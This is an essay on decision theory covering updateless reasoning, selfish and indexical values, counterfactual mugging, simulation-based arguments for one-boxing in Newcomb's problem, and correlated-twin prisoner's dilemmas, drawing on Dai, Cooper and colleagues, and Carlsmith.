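An agent that wants to be updateless also has to decide how much of its knowledge to set aside. Suppose the coin lands tails at noon, you see it land, and the predictor explains her offer at one o'clock. If you judge your policies by what you knew at half past twelve, paying has no advantage, because you already knew the coin had landed tails. If you judge them by what you knew at eleven, before the toss, paying is worth $4,950, but only if you add the terms of the offer, which you hadn't yet heard. The useful standpoint is therefore one you never had, in which you know the offer but not the result.

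Going back further brings in worse beliefs. As a child you may have followed a religion you have since rejected, and you didn't know most of what you know now. The policy of paying the predictor is best in advance only if the prior gives heads a chance of more than about 1%. An agent that was once convinced, for bad reasons, that coins nearly always land tails would therefore refuse to pay if it acted on that earlier prior. It seems perverse to let a mistake you have corrected decide what you do now. We could instead imagine an earlier self with good judgement and no evidence, much as Meacham proposes, but we would then have to specify what this self knows. If it has forgotten the digits of π, it may have forgotten other mathematics too, and it isn't clear what probability it should give to 2 + 2 = 5, or what policy it would choose if it took that possibility seriously.

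Even without answers to these questions, one can sympathize with updateless policies, because Guaranteed Payoffs is a less decisive objection than it looks. Suppose you take only the opaque box, carry it home and find the million inside. The clear box is still where you left it, with $1,000 in it, and nobody will stop you from taking it. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should go back for it. But a good predictor would have foreseen the second trip and left the opaque box empty. In this version, someone who hopes to earn the million by one-boxing must be willing to leave behind $1,000 that she knows she could have, so she can't object to updateless agents merely because they knowingly accept less. A causal theorist, who would have taken both boxes on the first visit, can still make that objection.

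The sympathy should have limits, because a rule against knowingly throwing money away also protects an agent from bad reasoning. An agent that has given up the rule and reasons from a standpoint it never occupied could talk itself into almost any sacrifice. It might conclude that a hitchhiker should refuse even a free ride out of the desert, since a policy of refusing would have discouraged the hitchhiker's younger self from making the trip. The case for paying the driver is stronger, because the hitchhiker in the desert wanted to be able to promise payment and knew the promise would secure a ride. The agent that finds $1 in the box never had such a plan, and the case for leaving the dollar depends entirely on a prior that someone else has to choose for it.

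## Whose future the agent cares about

An agent that pays after the coin has landed tails, or leaves a dollar in a transparent box, accepts a loss for the sake of situations it now knows it isn't in. If it cares only about what happens to it from now on, it gets nothing in return, and the argument for causal reasoning starts from such an agent. Caring only about one's own future has some odd properties that cause trouble for both sides, though critics of FDT usually treat it as an ordinary desire that any decision theory should be able to serve.

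### Fixed and self-pointing values

Suppose Alice is a selfish computer program. Her makers could write a description of her into her utility function, so that she wants as much pleasure as possible for any program descended from the one they switched on that day. Her values would then stay the same whatever she learned and however old she became. Or they could make her want pleasure for "me, from now on". Words such as "me" and "now" are *indexical*, meaning that what they refer to depends on who uses them and when, and values that rely on them are called indexical values. Alice's indexical values would change as she learned and aged, even though their wording stayed the same. She would stop caring about a pleasure once it was over, and about a copy of herself once she learned that she wasn't that copy.

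The comments on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* include an example of how this can set an agent against its earlier self. Someone is about to copy Alice. Afterwards, one of the copies must choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, Alice thinks she is equally likely to end up as either copy. She expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units if the chooser will be selfish, and 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit if it will be generous. She therefore hopes the chooser will be generous, and would bind her successors to be generous if she could. But the copy that has to choose knows which one it is, and it takes the 1 unit for itself.

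The conflict in this example comes entirely from what Alice wants. No one predicts anything, and the two copies needn't reason alike. With the fixed utility function, which counts all her descendants equally, she would prefer the generous choice both before and after the copying.

### Freezing or rewinding

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai lists three ways to design a selfish agent:

- **It values its own perceptions.** AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, works like this. It tries to maximise the rewards that it perceives.
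- **It has a fixed utility function that includes a detailed description of itself.** An updateless agent can have values of this kind.
- **Its concern narrows as it learns.** It starts out caring about everyone, and whenever it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

In counterfactual mugging, the narrowing reverses the agent's choice even if its probabilities don't change. Before the toss, the agent cares about the version of itself that will see heads and the version that will see tails, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950. Once it sees tails, it no longer cares about the version that would have seen heads. Even if it still gives heads a 50% chance, as an updateless agent does, it places no value on the $10,000 that version would have received. Paying is now worth 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50, so it refuses.

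An agent that could foresee this would rewrite itself before the toss. Dai expects it to freeze its current values into a function that later observations can't alter. He says that only the design with the fixed description is stable, but that it doesn't fit people, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

One commenter replies that a brain could refer to its owner with a pointer instead of a description, much as a number stored in a computer can refer to a position in that computer's files. The number picks out the right data as long as it stays on that machine. This may well explain how people come to be selfish, but it doesn't make selfishness stable. If you copy the number to a machine with different files, it refers to something else, just as "me" refers to someone else after Alice has been copied.

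Dai also sees an alternative to freezing our values. An AI system would presumably judge its values by its current decision theory, but a person can wonder whether it was a mistake to let her observations narrow her concern. She might then rewind her values to an earlier state. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't say whether we should freeze our values, rewind them or leave them as they are.

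Premise 1 of the argument for causal reasoning describes an agent that has done none of this rewriting. The description is coherent and probably fits many people fairly well. But such an agent would, if it could, turn itself into one that no longer fits the description.

### Why "just use CDT" does not settle the matter

Someone with indexical values might decide to reason causally. Dai finds this unsatisfactory, because such a person would have a reason to give up both CDT and her indexical values as soon as she could modify herself. Alice would do so before the copying, because she can then cause the later choice to be generous, which is better by her present values.

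In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai says he is no longer sure that updateless decision theory (UDT) is even on the right track, and he puts indexical values first in a list of unsolved problems. UDT avoids this problem by assuming that the agent has no such values. Its utility function assigns a number to each complete history of the world, and a complete history doesn't mark the agent's own place in it. But people do seem to have values that depend on their own place in the world.

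A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* thinks the problem is the agent's values. The commenter argues that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so failing to care about them is irrational. The commenter compares this to people who plan to wait for a larger reward but take a smaller one when it is close at hand. On this view, copies who disagree, like a person's earlier and later selves, should be able to negotiate and settle on consistent values.

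This is good advice for Alice before she is copied. It is less persuasive for a copy that has already woken up, made no commitment and learned that it is the one choosing. The other copy has nothing to offer it. The choosing copy can also reply, as causal theorists do in Newcomb's problem, that it isn't bound by a commitment Alice would have liked to make before the copying.

Whom an agent ends up caring about also depends on when it fixes its values. Suppose someone copies Alice on Monday, Alice rewrites herself on Wednesday, and someone copies her again on Friday. On Wednesday, "me, from now on" still includes both of the agents that will exist after Friday's copying, so she makes sure that they will care about each other. It no longer includes Monday's copy, so her new, fixed values leave that copy out. Son-of-CDT has a similar gap, since it ignores any dependence that existed before the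 agent changed its decision rule.

A LessWrong commenter uses this comparison to describe what is wrong with CDT. In the commenter's view, a CDT agent gradually becomes numb to everything outside its causal future, and so loses part of its values. Adopting Son-of-CDT stops the loss but doesn't restore the values already lost.

A CDT agent can care a great deal about a twin it will never be able to affect, just as a person can care whether her grandmother had a happy childhood. But by CDT's standard, none of the agent's acts will make a difference to the twin, so it behaves as though it didn't care. It won't give up even a dollar for the twin's sake, and it won't build a successor that would.

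### Whether the dispute is only about values

One commenter on omnizoid's debate with Heighn suggests that an FDT agent in effect values all its copies equally, while a CDT agent values only the copy it finds itself to be. The argument over which theory is rational would then be mostly about words. Dai thinks the suggestion helps explain why many people find updateless theories counterintuitive, but he sees substantial issues beyond the choice of words. He also corrects the claim of equal value, since an updateless agent may value some of its copies more than others, as long as its observations don't change how much it values each one.

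Heighn rejects the suggestion. He says that FDT, as a decision theory, doesn't specify what an agent should value. It uses whatever utility function the agent has, and in the twin prisoner's dilemma it recommends cooperating even to an agent that cares only about its own prison sentence.

Heighn is right about the twins, but the commenter had in mind cases such as Bomb and the transparent boxes, where one version of an agent makes itself worse off and other versions benefit. In these cases, it matters that FDT can't use every utility function. An agent can use FDT to maximise a particular person's wealth, but not to maximise "my wealth, now that I know I'm the one looking at a bomb", because FDT doesn't condition on what the agent has seen.

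Someone might try to express this wish as a fixed utility function. In the comments on MacAskill's critique, one participant suggests that a selfish person who has seen the bomb could become updateless from then on, with a utility function that counts only the versions of her that saw the bomb without having bound themselves. This would save her. Suppose her happy life is worth $10 million to her, and she assigns zero value to burning and to any history in which nobody sees a bomb. A policy of taking Right almost guarantees that someone she cares about will exist and keep a life worth $9,999,900, while a policy of taking Left is worth nothing to her.

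But this function assigns no value to a history in which the predictor never plants a bomb, because that history contains nobody she cares about. No ordinary selfish person thinks that way. Dai replies that someone who adopted such a function would be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might reasonably want to think for a long time before adopting it. She probably couldn't make the change binding anyway.

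Values explain part of the dispute. When a choice would help only other versions of the agent, and the agent knows it isn't one of them, anyone who cares about those versions will find FDT's advice much easier to accept. But the two theories also disagree about what an agent that cares only about itself should do when it stands to gain, as in the cases of the twins and the shut box.

### If you might be the simulation

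A causal theorist who thinks they may be the predictor's simulation can also take one box without changing theories. If the predictor fills the opaque box only when the simulation takes one box, and the theorist can't tell whether they are the simulation or the real agent, then taking one box may cause the predictor to fill it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar suggestion in 2005, and several others have made it since.

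If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. Cooper and colleagues work out the case in which you think each is equally likely:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

With the usual sums of $1,000 and $1 million, and even odds that you are the simulation, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing under CDT. One-boxing is still worth more as long as the chance that you are the simulation is above about 0.1%.

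A CDT agent that may be a simulation thinks it controls either the prediction or the real choice, but doesn't know which. Under FDT, a single output determines both.

The calculation is harder when the predictor is less reliable. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who tosses a coin and is right 75% of the time. If the coin lands heads, she fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Judged in advance, one-boxing is still worth $499,000 more on average ($750,000 against $251,000).

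The real agent exists however the coin lands, but the simulation exists only after tails. Philosophers disagree about how likely you are to be the simulation in such cases. Their standard example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. "Halfers" keep the chance of tails at 1/2, because you were going to face the boxes however the coin landed. They divide that half equally between the two agents in the tails case, so the chance that you are the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" give equal probability to each of the three situations you might be in (real after heads, real after tails and simulated after tails), so the chance is 1/3.

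With a million dollars at stake, the difference between 1/4 and 1/3 doesn't affect the choice, but it can with a smaller prize:

| Method | Chance of being the simulation | One-boxing's advantage, prize of $1,000,000 | One-boxing's advantage, prize of $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance calculation | none assumed | $499,000 | $250 |
| CDT with halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 | −$125 |
| CDT with thirding | 1/3 | $332,667 | $167 |

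When the prize is $2,500, the halfer takes both boxes even though one-boxing is the better policy in advance. The thirder's choice matches the advance calculation for any prize in this problem, because the thirder's figure is always two-thirds of the advance figure.

### How far the result extends

This agreement between thirding and the advance calculation holds more generally. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when an agent's only unusual influence is through exact copies of itself, a thirder who reasons causally can always follow the best advance policy without wanting to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and twins that resemble the agent less closely.

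Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug in between that stops her from remembering her first choice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

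F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, on each occasion, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, noted what most of them did, and did the same with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. A thirder in Dorothea's place therefore thinks she has a 6/7 chance of being a simulation, and weighs what cooperating would cause if she is simulated and if she is real.

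If no set of simulations would reproduce the dependence exactly, the agent can still divide its belief among the things that depend on its policy, giving more weight to those that respond more strongly to changes in it. Cooper and colleagues prove that if this response is smooth, a CDT agent with such beliefs can follow the policy that is best in advance by the evidential standard, and would then see no reason to change it.

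Other policies may be just as stable for a causal reasoner, however. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which earns her 2.19 on average. Always defecting is also stable and earns 2.08. So is cooperating about 36% of the time, which earns 1.68, the lowest average of any policy. The theorem shows that causal reasoning is compatible with the best policy, but not that a causal reasoner will adopt it.

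The smoothness condition also excludes some predictors, such as one who can read the exact probability that you will take one box and fills the opaque box only if that probability is at least 90%. Her response jumps at 90%, which could not happen if she relied on watching a fixed number of simulated choices, since no sample perfectly separates 89.9% from 90%. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable set of beliefs about who you are makes the best advance policy acceptable to a CDT agent. Beliefs are "reasonable" here if they give some probability to being any exact copy of yourself that may exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. The proof also assumes that whatever depends on the agent randomises afresh each time it acts. Cooper and colleagues show that the result can fail without this assumption, as it could if Theodora tossed one coin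 to settle both of her choices.

### A simulation with nothing to gain

All of these calculations assume that the simulation wants the real agent to have the money. As Bentham's Bulldog objected to defenders of FDT, a self-interested simulation has no such wish, and the predictor will presumably switch it off once it has chosen. With even odds, the calculation for a selfish agent becomes:

0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$500

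Taking one box is now worth $500 less than taking both, so the objection is equally strong against a causal theorist who hopes to collect the million this way. Giving the simulation a future in which to spend simulated money wouldn't help, because it would then face simulated boxes that someone had already filled, and would have the usual causal reason to take both.

The simulation argument does work for an agent whose selfishness is fixed. If Alice's utility function counts the wealth of a particular person outside the simulation, a simulated Alice wants that person to be rich. She only has to care slightly about the real agent. Suppose a simulation values each dollar the real agent receives at c times what it would value a dollar of its own. If Alice is equally likely to be simulated or real, one-boxing is better whenever c × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so c only has to be above 0.1%.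 Few people are likely to care less than that about someone with all their memories and plans. But premise 1 describes someone who does, and the simulation argument gives her no reason to leave the $1,000.

Even for an agent that cares fully about the real person, the argument doesn't settle which box to take in Bomb, because it favors whichever one the agent already expects to take. This happens in the version where the simulation also sees a bomb, if the agent counts as a thirder does. If it expects to take Left, the real person will almost never see a bomb, so anyone who sees one is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left saves the real person $100. If it expects to take Right, the real person will nearly always see a bomb too, so an agent that sees one has about a 50% chance of being real, and of burning to death if it takes Left. Right is then clearly better. An agent with purely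 indexical values takes Right regardless of what it expects, since its choice matters to it only if it is real.

Some predictors don't need a simulation. One who reads an agent's DNA might never run anything that could wonder whether it was real. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with an accurate prediction anyway, because the prediction behaves exactly as the agent does. This stretches the idea of being uncertain who you are, because you can be unsure whether you are a person or a simulation, but it is much less clear that you could be a prediction someone has only written down.

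### Twins who know which one they are

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which there is still pressure to cooperate even though you are selfish and know who you are. In it, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and doesn't care about its copies. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, takes it far away, and shows both of you the same things. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for yourself.

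Suppose you start out thinking there is a 1% chance that your copy will send the money. Under CDT, taking the $1,000 is then worth $11,000 and sending the million is worth $10,000. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong figure. Unless a machine breaks down, your copy must do whatever you do, so if you send the million you will receive a million. He imagines a whiteboard in each room. Whatever you write on yours will appear on your copy's, however far away it is, because your copy will write it too. Similarly, you can't get one of you to send the million while the other takes the $1,000. He thinks it would be crazy to take the $1,000.

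A CDT agent that is unsure which of the two it is still has no reason to cooperate. It wants money for whichever one it is, and taking the $1,000 makes that one $1,000 richer whatever the other does. Carlsmith then removes the uncertainty. Suppose you have a blue hat and your copy has a red one, or the people who made the copy changed its goals, so that you want to build a flourishing society and it wants to make paperclips. You now know which one you are, but Carlsmith thinks you should still cooperate if your choices are closely enough correlated.

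The hats weaken the argument a little. Since the two of you no longer see the same things, it is no longer logically necessary that you choose alike, and you have to judge how much a hat or a new goal might affect the decision. But it would be strange if the colour of a hat made much difference.

Cooper and colleagues discuss a similar problem with twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whose shoes are different colours. If Dorothea may consider only possibilities in which she sees what she actually sees, CDT can again fail to permit the best advance policy. They therefore allow her to give some probability to being in Theodora's position, even though she can see that her own shoes are a different colour. This works mathematically, but it is hard to take literally as a belief, because Dorothea knows she isn't Theodora. The probability really measures how strongly Theodora's choice depends on hers,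 and a causal theorist has no evident reason to let that dependence affect Dorothea's choice.

The twins are also a harder case for the critic than Bomb is. The agent satisfies premise 1, knows who it is, and would receive the million in its own future. It doesn't have to give up anything for a version of itself that it knows it isn't. A causal theorist can still say that taking the $1,000 leaves the agent better off whatever its copy does, but that argument holds the copy's choice fixed, and self-interest alone doesn't require the agent to do that, as with the shut box. Perfect twins always make the same choice, so neither can leave with $1,001,000.

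The advice changes if the agent learns, before choosing, that its copy has already sent the money. The agent can then gain $1,000 by keeping its own money, and a CDT agent does so. The copy chose without this news, so the two are not choosing on the same information. An FDT agent therefore keeps its money too, unless the copy's choice depended on how the agent would respond to the news.
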